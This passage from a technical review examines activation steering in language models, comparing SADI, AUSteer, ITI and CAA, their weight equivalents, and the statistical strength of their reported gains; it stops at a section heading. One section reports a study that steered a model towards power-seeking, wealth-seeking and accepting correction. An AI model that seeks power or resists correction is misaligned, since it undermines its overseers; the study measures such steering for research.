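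In LLaMA2, a factor on a neuron or on one head's output is not cancelled in this way, because the model adds the component's output to the running sum without normalising it first. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output before adding it, which would cancel a factor on the block's whole output.

### Writing an edit into the weights

Some edits can go into the model's weights once, after which the model needs no extra computation or special code. Neurons are the easiest case. The feed-forward block adds $n_u w_u$ for each neuron, and

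$$(k\,n_u)\,w_u = n_u\,(k\,w_u),$$

so multiplying the neuron by $k$ is the same as multiplying its column of output weights by $k$. In LLaMA2-7B that means changing 4,096 numbers per neuron. For an attention head, one multiplies the matrix that expands the head's 128 numbers into 4,096. For a single coordinate of the head's output, one multiplies only the matching column.

A constant steering vector acts as a bias, a fixed list of numbers that a layer adds to its result. If a layer computes $Wx + b$ from its input $x$, adding $\alpha v$ to the result is the same as replacing $b$ with $b + \alpha v$, which is how Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write steering in *Why Steering Works*. Glass and colleagues write that a constant shift cannot be absorbed into the weights, while *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) says that it can. The two statements are compatible if Glass and colleagues use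 "weights" to mean only the matrices and the other paper includes biases. LLaMA2's layers have no biases, so a user would have to add one to the architecture.

| Edit during the run | Permanent equivalent |
|---|---|
| Multiply a neuron by $k$ | Multiply its output column by $k$ |
| Multiply a head's output by $k$ | Multiply the head's output matrix by $k$ |
| Add a constant vector to the hidden state after a layer | Add the vector to that layer's output as a bias |
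| Multiply the whole hidden state after a layer by $c$ | Divide the output matrices of all later blocks by $c$ |
| Multiply one hidden-state coordinate after a layer by $k$ | Approximate only |

The last case is harder because the hidden state is a sum, not the output of one matrix. Rescaling how later blocks read and write that coordinate compensates only approximately, because the root mean square in each normalisation is then slightly wrong, by a factor that varies with the text. *Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal* (2026) reports such a factor for a closely related normalisation and found that it did not matter in practice. If the scaling may begin at the embedding instead of at a middle layer, it can be done exactly by multiplying that coordinate's row in the embedding and in every output matrix.

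All these permanent edits apply to every token of every text. A bias, for example, cannot leave the user's prompt unsteered the way CAA does. Fixed weights also cannot reproduce a gate or a strength that changes from one text to the next.

### Scaling and shifting together

The two operations combine into

$$h' = s \odot h + b ,$$

where $s$ holds a factor and $b$ a shift for each coordinate. Some methods learn both by training. The combination removes the main restrictions of scaling alone, because the shift can switch on a coordinate at zero and can move the reference point: scaling around $c$ is the case $s = 1+\delta$ and $b = -\delta c$. With a factor of 0, the shift sets a coordinate to a fixed value whatever the text.

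Xu and colleagues place such edits in a larger family,

$$h' = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,x + (b + m_2\,\Delta b),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are strengths. A steering vector changes only the bias. Scaling changes the matrix, but only by multiplying each of its rows by a number. For an activation of 4,096 coordinates, that leaves 4,096 numbers to choose, against 16.8 million in a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. In their experiments on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, constant vectors and matrix edits responded to strength in much the same way. The model's preference for the wanted concept first rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off, while the coherence of its answers was best near zero strength. They did not test element-wise factors, but their results are a warning against assuming that a shift that depends on the text must behave better than a constant one.

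What an edit can do also depends on where it acts. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) study a simplified layer that turns $x$ into $x + W F(x)$, where $F(x)$ stands for the neurons. Changing $W$ affects only the second term, while multiplying the finished sum by a matrix affects both terms together. They prove that neither edit alone can produce arbitrary combinations of $x$ and $F(x)$, but that the two together can produce almost any. The location matters for scaling too. Suppose a hidden-state coordinate enters the layer at 2 and the feed-forward block adds −1, giving 1. Doubling the finished coordinate raises it to 2, whereas doubling the neurons changes the update to −2 and lowers the result to 0.

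Adila and colleagues also measured how closely trained steering matches full fine-tuning on six benchmarks of reasoning and reading. Their main method applies a small trained matrix to the hidden state in every layer, and its average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. This matrix mixes coordinates, so the result does not carry over to scaling each activation by its own factor. A single trained vector per layer fell short of fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. The smallest version of the matrix, whose shift varies with the text, did better than the vector in three of four models, but it also had more parameters to train. A constant shift can therefore come fairly close to full fine-tuning when it is trained. The theory behind the comparison holds only for small edits.

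The strongest theoretical results on scaling and shifting come from work on normalisation layers, which multiply each coordinate by a learned factor and often add a learned shift. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only these factors and shifts in image-recognition networks, keeping all other weights frozen at random values. The networks reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images. On the much harder ImageNet, the right answer was among the network's top five predictions 32% of the time.

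Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, proved how far this can go. Take any target network whose layers have $d$ units and use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A larger network with random, frozen weights can reproduce it exactly, on inputs of bounded length, if one chooses only the factors and shifts. Two random layers stand in for each target layer, the first expanding $d$ numbers to $d^2$ and the second shrinking them back. The shifts keep the numbers in the wide layer positive, so that the ReLU cuts nothing off. What remains is

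$$A\,\text{diag}(s)\,B = W^{*},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the random matrices, $s$ holds the $d^2$ factors, and $W^{*}$ is the target's weight matrix. This is a set of $d^2$ linear equations in $d^2$ unknowns, and Giannou and colleagues prove that it has a solution with probability 1. The factors do the work of reproducing the matrix, which shifts alone could not do in this construction.

The theorem requires as many factors as the target matrix has weights. For $d = 4{,}096$, the wide layer would need about 16.8 million units, while a feed-forward block in LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 neurons. Giannou and colleagues also give a narrower construction that uses many more layers and skip connections. Neither version covers attention or the trained weights of a real language model.

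## SADI: scaling selected heads, hidden states and neurons

Wang and colleagues presented Semantics-Adaptive Dynamic Intervention (SADI) at the ICLR conference in 2025. The method compares activations on contrastive pairs, picks those that differ most, and multiplies them all by the same factor. Unlike the factors in the networks above, this one doesn't come from training or from solving equations.

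### From contrastive pairs to scaled activations

In the first of SADI's three steps, the experimenter runs the model on contrastive pairs and calculates the average difference $D_i$, positive minus negative, for every element $i$ that the method could edit. When Feng and colleagues reran SADI as a baseline for AUSteer, they used at most 1,000 pairs per task, as in SADI's original setup.

Second, the experimenter turns the differences into a mask that keeps the top $K$ elements:

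$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_i \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest differences,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Third, when the model processes a new text, SADI multiplies the selected elements of that text's activations by $1 + \delta$. It uses $D_i$ only to rank the elements, so neither the size nor the sign of $D_i$ affects how this step changes a selected element.

Wang and colleagues call the product $\delta\,(m \odot h)$ a dynamic steering vector. It differs between texts only because the activation $h$ does, since the mask $m$ and the factor $\delta$ are fixed for each task. Luo and colleagues group SADI with conditional steering methods, but its formula contains no gate, so it scales the selected elements whether or not a text needs steering. If the edit covers every token, the head and neuron variants are equivalent to a permanent change in the weights, as the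 previous section showed for any fixed factor on a head or neuron.

The user has to choose $K$ and $\delta$ by trying several values of each. According to Feng and colleagues, the best settings for such methods vary from task to task.

### What counts as an element

SADI has three variants, which edit hidden states, neurons or attention heads. An element is one coordinate in the hidden-state variant and one neuron in the neuron variant.

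The head variant appears to treat each whole head as one element, although Wang and colleagues describe the scaling as element-wise. Feng and colleagues count the activations it edits in LLaMA2-7B as the number of selected heads times 128, the full length of a head's output. On this reading, the candidates are the model's 1,024 heads, far fewer than in the other two variants. Ranking them requires reducing each head's 128 differences to a single number, such as the length of the difference vector.

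The head variant doesn't always edit fewer numbers than whole-vector steering. Feng and colleagues give a range of 2 to 64 selected heads. Two heads output 256 numbers in total, but 64 heads output 8,192, twice the 4,096 that CAA changes when it steers one layer.

Ranking by the raw difference also favours elements with large values. Feng and colleagues point out that activations tend to grow with depth, which makes differences hard to compare across layers. Noise can also distort the ranking. Suppose one coordinate is unrelated to the task, but its difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 50. Averaged over 1,000 pairs, that difference has a standard error of about 1.6, so by chance it could outrank a small coordinate that is higher by exactly 1 in every pair.

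For neurons, the ranking also depends on where the experimenter measures the value. SADI uses the output of the nonlinear function, which LLaMA2 then multiplies by a second number. If that output is 2 for both good and bad examples, while the second number is 1 for good ones and −1 for bad ones, the neuron's contribution differs by 4. SADI still records a difference of zero, so it could leave the neuron out.

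### The sign problem

SADI's positive $\delta$ moves every selected coordinate away from zero, which is sometimes the wrong direction. The table shows three coordinates whose averages on good and bad examples differ by the same amount.

| Good average | Bad average | Difference | Good average after scaling by 1.5 | Bad average after scaling by 1.5 | Factor that turns the bad average into the good one |
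|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | 2 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 1/3 |

All three coordinates have $D_i = 2$, so SADI ranks them equally. In the first row, scaling works as intended, moving an activation at the bad average from 1 to 1.5, towards the good average of 3. In the third row, scaling moves an activation at the good average from −1 to −1.5, a quarter of the way to the bad average. It also moves an activation at −3 to −4.5, further from the good average, so this coordinate needs a factor below 1. The second row lies between these cases, because scaling moves an activation away from zero, whether it is positive or negative.

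A factor above 1 moves an activation from the bad average towards the good one only if the two averages have the same sign and the good one is larger in absolute value. $D_i$ alone does not show whether this holds, so the experimenter would have to look at the two averages separately. The first step of SADI could supply them without extra computation. A steering vector avoids the problem, since adding a quarter of the difference raises all three coordinates by 0.5.

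If the ranking ignored the sign of $D_i$, it could also select coordinates with a good average of 1 and a bad average of 3, and scaling would again move the good average towards the bad one. AUSteer uses a negative factor for such coordinates, but it would still amplify the coordinate in the third row, because its rule depends only on which example, good or bad, has the higher value.

The problem affects the three variants differently. LLaMA2's nonlinear function never returns a value below about −0.28, so a neuron measured at its output can't have averages of −1 and −3. Hidden-state coordinates can take large values of either sign, so they can. For a whole head, the problem depends on the length of the output vector. If a head's average output is (1, 1) on good examples and (2, 2) on bad ones, scaling the good average by 1.5 gives (1.5, 1.5), which is halfway to the bad average.

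Scaling can still help because it widens the gap between good and bad activations, from 2 to 3 in every row of the table. This matters most in multiple-choice tasks, where the right answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. A constant vector that promotes a letter promotes the same one on every question, while scaling amplifies whatever a head contributes on each question.

Suppose the selected heads raise the logit of the correct answer by 0.8 relative to the wrong one, while the rest of the model lowers it by 1.0. The model answers wrongly, by a margin of 0.2. Multiplying the heads' contribution by 1.5 raises it to 1.2, and the model answers correctly if nothing else changes. On a question where the same heads favour the wrong answer, scaling pushes the model further towards that answer. Accuracy improves only if, on questions where the selected heads and the rest of the model disagree, the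 heads favour the correct answer more often.

### Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks

Wang and colleagues compared the three variants with ITI and CAA on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The table gives average accuracy over seven multiple-choice tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Gain over the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 64.85 | – |
| ITI | 67.72 | 2.87 |
| CAA | 68.42 | 3.57 |
| SADI, hidden states | 66.14 | 1.29 |
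| SADI, neurons | 67.24 | 2.39 |
| SADI, heads | 70.08 | 5.23 |

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that SADI outperforms established baselines "by substantial margins". On these averages, only the head variant beats both vector methods, ITI and CAA, and it leads CAA by 1.66 percentage points. The other two variants score below both methods.

Full fine-tuning averaged 90.59% on the six tasks that have training data. The head variant's average also includes a seventh task, but this cannot explain the gap. Even if the head variant had scored zero on that task, its average on the other six would be only 81.8%.

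The head variant's lead also varies by task. On COPA, where the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects, it scored 78.80%, against 77.20% for ITI and 75.20% for CAA. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, CAA scored 74.98%, slightly above the head variant's 74.35%. On WinoGrande, where the model decides which of two things a sentence refers to, the head variant scored 53.04% and ITI 52.80%. The unsteered model scored 50.91% on WinoGrande, hardly better than guessing, and none of the methods changed that score much.

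Feng and colleagues list 500 test questions for COPA and 1,267 for WinoGrande, so SADI's lead over ITI is only eight questions on COPA and three on WinoGrande. An accuracy of 79% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is more than SADI's 1.6-point lead on COPA.

### When scaling hidden states fails

On StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a short story from two options, scaling hidden states reduced accuracy to 55.99%, not far above chance, while scaling heads reached 79.75%. This task accounts for about 86% of the gap between the two variants' averages, and on the other six tasks they differ by only about 0.6 points on average. Scaling heads instead of hidden states therefore helps mainly by avoiding large drops like this one, and less by raising accuracy on a typical task.

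A similar collapse occurred in Mistral, another open model. When Wang and colleagues scaled its hidden states, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 71.80% to 49.43%, about what random guessing would achieve. Scaling heads lowered accuracy much less, to 67.38%.

Several properties of hidden states could explain why this variant is fragile. A value of zero in a hidden state has no clear meaning, as the previous section explained, whereas a head whose output is zero adds nothing. Ranking by raw differences also tends to select large coordinates, and scaling these up shrinks the others after normalisation. This shrinkage grows quickly with the scaling factor. If the selected coordinates hold half the squared length, a factor of 6 shrinks the others by 77%.

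Hidden-state edits can also compound, because the running sum carries a scaled coordinate into the next layer, where SADI may scale it again. If the mask selects the same coordinate in ten successive layers and the layers add little to it, scaling by 1.5 each time multiplies it by about 58. Large coordinates often stay large from layer to layer, so the mask could plausibly select the same ones repeatedly. The model computes each head's output and each neuron afresh, so SADI scales each of them only once. Limiting the hidden-state mask to a single layer would show how much of the damage comes from compounding.

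The results on TruthfulQA show another kind of failure. In the multiple-choice version, MC1, a model gets a question right if it gives the one correct answer a higher probability than every wrong answer. Scaling hidden states doubled accuracy on MC1, from 33.41% to 67.07%. But when the model wrote its own answers, the same scaling reduced the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 66.50% to 25.38%.

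The difference between the two tasks may explain this. In MC1 the model only assigns probabilities to answers it is given. The contrastive pairs also consist of a question followed by a finished answer, so the mask selects coordinates that distinguish correct from wrong answers after they have been written. Scaling these coordinates should help the model score answers, but it doesn't necessarily help the model write a correct one. An edit that damages fluency also does more harm in free text, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. The combined score doesn't show whether the answers became less truthful, less informative or both.

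A model can become more accurate on multiple-choice questions while its writing gets much worse. The averages over the seven tasks would not show this, because all seven are multiple-choice.

### Separating the mask from the multiplication

Two ablations by Wang and colleagues test whether the selection and the scaling each matter. In the first, a random mask did worse than the mask based on contrastive pairs, so the choice of elements contributes to the result. But the mean difference may not be the best way to choose them. In AUSteer, choosing by mean difference gave an average accuracy of 83.12% on Gemma2-9B-it, compared with 83.96% for counting how consistently a coordinate differs and 79.08% for random choice.

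The second ablation kept the mask but added a fixed vector to the selected elements instead of scaling them. Scaling reached 78.80% accuracy on COPA and 79.75% on StoryCloze, compared with 71.20% and 69.42% for the fixed vector.

These gaps of 7.6 and 10.3 points probably overstate the advantage of multiplying. On COPA, the fixed vector improved on the unsteered model's 70.80% by only 0.4 points, or two questions. ITI, which also adds fixed vectors to selected heads, gained 6.4 points on the same task, so adding can work better than it did in this ablation. The strength may have been wrong for a fixed vector, or the heads with the largest mean differences may be poor places to add one. ITI chooses both its heads and its strengths differently.

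Feng and colleagues steered a single head of LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the seventh in layer 27, and obtained 71.56% on BoolQ with ITI and 73.70% with SADI, compared with 70.52% without steering. Both methods edited the same 128 numbers, so the choice of head cannot explain the 2.1-point difference between them, which amounts to about 70 of the 3,270 test questions. AUSteer lost a similar 1.9 points when Feng and colleagues replaced its proportional shift with a fixed one. Multiplying therefore seems to have a real advantage, but a much smaller one than in the ablation by Wang and colleagues.

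On BoolQ, scaling one head produced 3.2 of the 3.8 points that SADI's full head variant gained, so SADI needs to edit only a small part of the model to get most of that gain.

Together, these comparisons support multiplying more than they support editing single numbers. SADI's best variant scales whole heads by one factor, which leaves the direction of each head's output unchanged. The two variants that select single coordinates or neurons had lower averages, but they edit different parts of the model, so this comparison cannot show whether finer selection within a head would help or hurt.

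### Results on newer models

Feng and colleagues ran the head variant, ITI and CAA on two newer models, using the same contrastive pairs for all methods and tuning each method's settings. The table gives average accuracy over BoolQ, COPA, WinoGrande and two sets of maths problems. For LLaMA2, they took the results for the first three tasks from earlier papers.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SADI, heads |
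|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.01 | 58.97 | 58.47 | 59.49 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 78.21 | 81.17 | 81.11 | 82.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.64 | 80.16 | 80.63 | 80.80 |

SADI has the highest average of the three methods in every model, but it leads the better vector method by only 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 points. On Qwen3-8B, SADI beat CAA by 1.3 points on one maths set, SVAMP, but lost to it by 2.5 points on the other, MAWPS. These sets have 300 and 355 test questions, so the gaps are four and nine questions.

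On the reasoning tasks, Feng and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. Some of the gain from each of the three methods may therefore come from the model answering in the expected form more often, rather than from better reasoning.

SADI's results are less uniform on free text. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, it had the best detoxification score in all three models, with 78.07 on Qwen3-8B against 76.23 for CAA and 75.15 for ITI. In a second test, an AI judge compared steered and unsteered answers to 200 prompts. SADI produced the largest gain in win rate on LLaMA2 and Gemma2 but the smallest on Qwen3, where it gained 25.5 points, ITI 26 and CAA 27. Scaling heads does not seem to make free text collapse as scaling hidden states did on TruthfulQA.

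### The cost on unrelated tasks

SADI has a clearer advantage in preserving the model's other capabilities. Luo and colleagues steered LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct towards truthfulness, seeking power, seeking wealth and accepting correction. An AI judge rated how strongly each answer showed the last three behaviours, from 1 to 4. The researchers then tested the steered models on following instructions, science questions, everyday reasoning and maths, using the steering strength that had worked best for each behaviour.

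| | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three behaviours, average rating | 1.83 | 2.44 | 2.46 | 2.43 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful × informative (%) | 46.1 | 66.8 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| Following instructions (%) | 26.2 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| Science questions (%) | 66.3 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 48.8 |
| Everyday reasoning (%) | 70.5 | 45.2 | 27.5 | 58.8 |
| Maths (%) | 75.2 | 20.6 | 14.0 | 58.6 |

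The three methods changed the behaviours by almost the same amount, but average accuracy on the four unrelated tests fell by only 14 points with SADI, compared with 33 with ITI and 39 with CAA. The high TruthfulQA score shows that scaling can also improve answers the model writes itself.

The setup may exaggerate the difference. Luo and colleagues chose each strength only for its effect on the behaviour, so a method might have kept much more accuracy at a slightly weaker setting. Panickssery and colleagues used modest strengths for CAA and found little damage to general knowledge. Luo and colleagues also applied the baselines that work on attention heads to all heads in all layers, which removes ITI's usual selection of 48 heads. If they did the same with SADI, its mask played no part in its result here.

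SADI's advantage was smallest in following instructions, where it reduced accuracy from 26.2% to 15.5%, one point above the result with CAA. A method that Luo and colleagues designed to protect attention to important tokens kept accuracy at 25.0% on the same test, but raised the TruthfulQA score only to 65.9%.

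## Steering single coordinates

SADI's best variant multiplies every coordinate of a selected head's output by the same factor. AUSteer (Feng et al., ICLR 2026) instead ranks all the individual coordinates of the model's head outputs, or of its feed-forward outputs, and scales at most 100 of them, each by its own factor.

### What one coordinate controls

When a weight matrix $W$ multiplies an activation $x$, the result is a sum of the matrix's columns, each weighted by one coordinate of $x$:

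$$Wx = \sum_i x_i\,W_{:,i} .$$

Suppose the columns are (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the activation is (3, −1). The result is 3 × (1, 0) − 1 × (2, 1) = (1, −1). Doubling the activation's first coordinate changes the result to (4, −1), a shift of (3, 0) along the first column. Scaling a coordinate therefore has the same effect as scaling its column, or atomic unit.

This description fits the head variant of AUSteer exactly. There $x$ is the head's 128 numbers and $W$ is the matrix that expands them to 4,096, so each coordinate controls how much of one column of $W$ is added to the running sum. The feed-forward variant is different, because Feng and colleagues count 4,096 coordinates per layer in LLaMA2-7B, which matches the size of the block's output and not its 11,008 neurons. Scaling one of these coordinates has the same effect as scaling one row of the block's last matrix. Every later matrix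 that reads the hidden state has a column for that coordinate. In the final vocabulary matrix, this column holds 32,000 numbers, one for each token, so changing the coordinate raises some logits and lowers others.

The idea that such vectors favour particular tokens comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They took the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the hidden state, multiplied it by the vocabulary matrix, and asked graduate students to look for patterns among the 30 highest-scoring tokens. For one vector in GPT-2, these included "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". Across GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fitted a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

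Geva and colleagues also used this to steer GPT-2. They picked ten neurons whose vectors promote harmless words such as "safe" and "thank", and held each neuron's activation at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Unlike scaling, fixing the activation switches a neuron on even when its activation would otherwise be near zero.

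Feng and colleagues tested whether different coordinates of one head favour different tokens. They raised the steering strength on coordinates 44 and 84 from 10 to 100,000, and the model's predictions converged to a different distribution for each. This is almost inevitable, because at a huge strength one column dominates the hidden state, and RMSNorm keeps only the resulting direction. The test confirms that the two columns favour different tokens, but it doesn't show how much a moderate factor changes the output.

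### The best coordinate in one head

Feng and colleagues steered every fourth coordinate of the seventh head in layer 27 of LLaMA2-7B-Chat, one at a time, and measured accuracy on BoolQ. Accuracy rose for some of the 32 coordinates and fell for others. Steering coordinate 84 alone gave 74.53%, compared with 70.52% without steering and 73.70% when SADI scaled the whole head. They found similar variation in two other heads and in two feed-forward blocks.

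The lead over SADI is 0.83 percentage points, or 27 of 3,270 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}} .$$

Each method's score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.1 points, which is larger than the lead.

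Miller recommends comparing two methods question by question when both answer the same questions, because much of the noise then cancels. In such a comparison, a lead of 27 questions would be significant at the 5% level if there were fewer than about 190 questions that only one of the methods got right. There may be that few, since both methods edit the same head, but the published averages are not enough to tell. Repeating the test would also reduce the noise. For a coding benchmark of 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at 4%, or 1–2% after averaging over repeated answers.

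Coordinate 84 was also the best of 32, which biases its score upward. If all 32 coordinates were equally good and each measurement had an independent error of 0.4 points, the best would score about 0.8 points too high on average, enough to account for the whole lead over SADI.

The gain over the unsteered model is better supported. It is 4.0 points, or 3.6 standard errors even without pairing, and it remains significant after correcting for the 32 coordinates tried. So scaling one coordinate can improve accuracy on this task, though the sweep doesn't show that it works better than scaling the whole head. Steering four good coordinates together gave a further improvement, and including two harmful ones reduced it. Feng and colleagues probably chose these coordinates on the same questions they used to score the combinations, since the unsteered accuracy is the same in the sweep and in their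 main results.

It is less clear why coordinate 84 helps. Feng and colleagues show that steering it raises "yes" and lowers "no" on a question whose answer is "yes". According to *BoolQ* (2019), which introduced the dataset, 62.31% of the training questions have that answer. A coordinate that only pushes the model towards "yes" could therefore raise accuracy without improving the model's reading of the question. Changing about 530 test answers from "no" to "yes" would produce the full gain of 4.0 points if "yes" were correct for 62% of them, as in the training set. Reporting accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no" would show whether this happened.

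*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that helps a model name the capital of a US state. In most examples, steering this neuron alone, with strengths from 0 to 2, could switch the model's top answer from the capital, such as "Austin", to the state, such as "Texas". A single neuron can thus control a specific step in an answer, although this one was found by searching for the most influential neurons.

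### Counting instead of averaging

Trying every coordinate separately would take too long for a whole model, so AUSteer ranks them on contrastive pairs. For pair $j$, let $m_i^j$ be the value of coordinate $i$ on the good example minus its value on the bad one. AUSteer counts how often this difference is positive and how often it is negative:

$$r_i^{\text{pos}} = \frac{\#\{j : m_i^j > 0\}}{N}, \qquad r_i^{\text{neg}} = \frac{\#\{j : m_i^j < 0\}}{N}, \qquad s_i = \max(r_i^{\text{pos}}, r_i^{\text{neg}}).$$

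Here # means "the number of pairs for which", and $N$ is the total number of pairs. A coordinate that is higher on the good example in 850 of 1,000 pairs scores 0.85, and so does one that is lower in 850 pairs. AUSteer keeps the $k$ highest-scoring coordinates.

Counting ignores the size of the differences, so coordinates in late layers don't score higher just because they are larger. Large, noisy coordinates, which can distort SADI's ranking, score only about 0.5. Chance alone would not produce high scores either, since the highest score among 131,072 unrelated, independently varying coordinates would be about 0.57 on 1,000 pairs.

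A coordinate can still score high for a trivial reason. The two examples in a BoolQ pair differ only in the answer, so a coordinate that is simply higher when the last word is "yes" would be higher on the good example in about 62% of pairs, and so score about 0.62. Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions would lower this score to 0.5.

Feng and colleagues argue that the score also reflects what a coordinate does to the output. For small differences, the resulting change in the logits $o$ is roughly

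$$\Delta o \approx \frac{\partial o}{\partial x_i}\,m_i^j .$$

They infer that a positive $m_i^j$ tends to favour the good answer. But the formula also contains the slope $\partial o / \partial x_i$, which counting does not measure. If the slope is close to zero, the coordinate hardly affects the answer. If raising the coordinate lowers the good answer's logit, a positive difference favours the bad answer. The score therefore identifies coordinates that reliably distinguish good from bad examples, but only steering can show which of them affect the answer.

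### Large factors and flipped signs

AUSteer then scales each selected coordinate:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \gamma_i x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\, r_i^{\text{pos}} & \text{if } r_i^{\text{pos}} > r_i^{\text{neg}},\\ -\alpha\, r_i^{\text{neg}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The user sets the overall strength $\alpha$. Coordinates with higher scores get stronger edits, but since nearly all scores lie between 0.5 and 1, the strongest edit is at most about twice as strong as the weakest. Feng and colleagues call the edit promotion if the coordinate is usually higher on good examples, and suppression otherwise.

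Feng and colleagues write that the update preserves the coordinate's sign, but this is guaranteed only for promoted coordinates, whose factor $1 + \gamma_i$ is always above 1. The factor for suppressed coordinates is $1 - \alpha\, r_i^{\text{neg}}$, which is negative when $\alpha\, r_i^{\text{neg}}$ exceeds 1, so the sign flips. The best strengths they report run from 8 to 100. The table gives the factors for a score of 0.8.

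| Strength $\alpha$ | Factor for a promoted coordinate | Factor for a suppressed coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.4 | −5.4 |
| 50 | 41 | −39 |
| 100 | 81 | −79 |

Even at the lowest reported strength and a score of 0.5, the factor for a suppressed coordinate is −3. At these settings, suppression therefore reverses the coordinate's sign and makes it several times larger in magnitude, rather than just weakening it. For example, if a coordinate averages 1 on good examples and 3 on bad ones, a factor of −5.4 turns 3 into −16.2. This moves the coordinate in the right direction, but almost ten times as far as needed to reach the good average.

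The shift, $\gamma_i x_i$, can also go in the wrong direction, because it reverses when $x_i$ is negative. Yet the sign of a head coordinate is arbitrary. If we multiply by −1 both the weights that compute the coordinate and the column of weights it multiplies, the model gives the same output for every text, but a promoted coordinate becomes a suppressed one. With a score of 0.8 and a strength of 8, AUSteer would then multiply the coordinate's contribution by 7.4 in the original model and by −5.4 in the altered one.

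Neither SADI nor a steering vector has this defect. SADI uses the same positive factor in both models, and the steering vector's coordinate changes sign with the column. AUSteer could avoid the defect by shifting the coordinate by $\gamma_i |x_i|$, which would move it in the intended direction whatever its sign.

Editing only a few coordinates can still move the activation a long way. Suppose all 128 numbers in a head's output have the same absolute value. Multiplying one of them by 41 moves the output as far as multiplying all 128 by about 4.5. The "Less" in the paper's subtitle, "Steering Less, Achieving More", refers to the number of edited coordinates, not to the distance the activation moves.

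### Accuracy on five tasks

Feng and colleagues tested AUSteer on the same five reasoning and maths tasks on which they reran SADI. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | Unsteered | SADI, heads | AUSteer, heads | AUSteer, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.01 | 59.49 | 59.64 | 61.34 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 78.21 | 82.05 | 82.83 | 83.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.64 | 80.80 | 83.21 | 81.50 |

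AUSteer has the higher average in every model, regardless of variant. The better test of finer selection is the comparison between the two methods that edit heads, where AUSteer leads by 0.15, 0.78 and 2.41 points. The feed-forward variant has larger leads on LLaMA2 and Gemma2, but it also changes where the edit happens.

Single tasks strongly affect these averages. On COPA in LLaMA2, AUSteer's head variant scored 75.40%, below SADI's 78.80%, while its feed-forward variant scored 82.80%. On COPA in Gemma2, the feed-forward variant scored 97.60% and SADI scored 92.40%. This gap accounts for more than half of the feed-forward variant's 1.91-point lead in the five-task average. That average has a standard error of about 0.7 points because the maths sets are small, so the lead is only suggestive unless a paired analysis confirms it.

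The feed-forward variant also did better than SADI on free text. It raised the detoxification score from 86.32 to 89.24 on LLaMA2 and from 78.07 to 81.65 on Qwen3, while on Gemma2 the two methods hardly differed, both scoring above 99. On the 200 prompts scored by an AI judge, its gains in win rate exceeded SADI's by 8.5, 4.5 and 8.5 points, but with so few prompts, each gain has a standard error of up to 7 points. Three human raters scored AUSteer 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than SADI on a five-point scale, both for quality and for meeting the goal.

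### Selection matters more than multiplication

An ablation on Gemma2 separates the effects of the two choices better than the comparison with SADI does. Feng and colleagues changed one part of the feed-forward variant at a time and remeasured the average across the five tasks.

| Version of AUSteer | Average accuracy (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.96 | – |
| Coordinates ranked by mean difference, as in SADI | 83.12 | 0.84 |
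| Same strength for all selected coordinates | 83.04 | 0.92 |
| Fixed vector added instead of scaling | 82.05 | 1.91 |
| Random coordinates | 79.08 | 4.88 |

The full method gains 5.75 points over the unsteered model. Choosing the coordinates at random keeps only 0.87 points of that gain. Adding a fixed vector to the selected coordinates, instead of multiplying them, keeps 3.84 points, about two-thirds. So most of the gain depends on choosing the right coordinates, and a smaller part on multiplying them. The two smallest losses are too close to the noise to show much about the counting score or the individual strengths.

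On the same tasks, the version that adds a fixed vector scores 0.9 points higher than both ITI and CAA, which add to many more numbers, and ties with SADI. These differences are small, and the methods edit different parts of the model, but they suggest that selecting coordinates helps with adding as well as with scaling. Cheng and colleagues had already found that a few coordinates of a steering vector keep most of its effect. A second comparison of adding and scaling on single coordinates would be useful. GAPS, a method by Fereidouni and colleagues, adds a vector to selected coordinates, but they did not compare it with AUSteer.

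### When more coordinates stop helping

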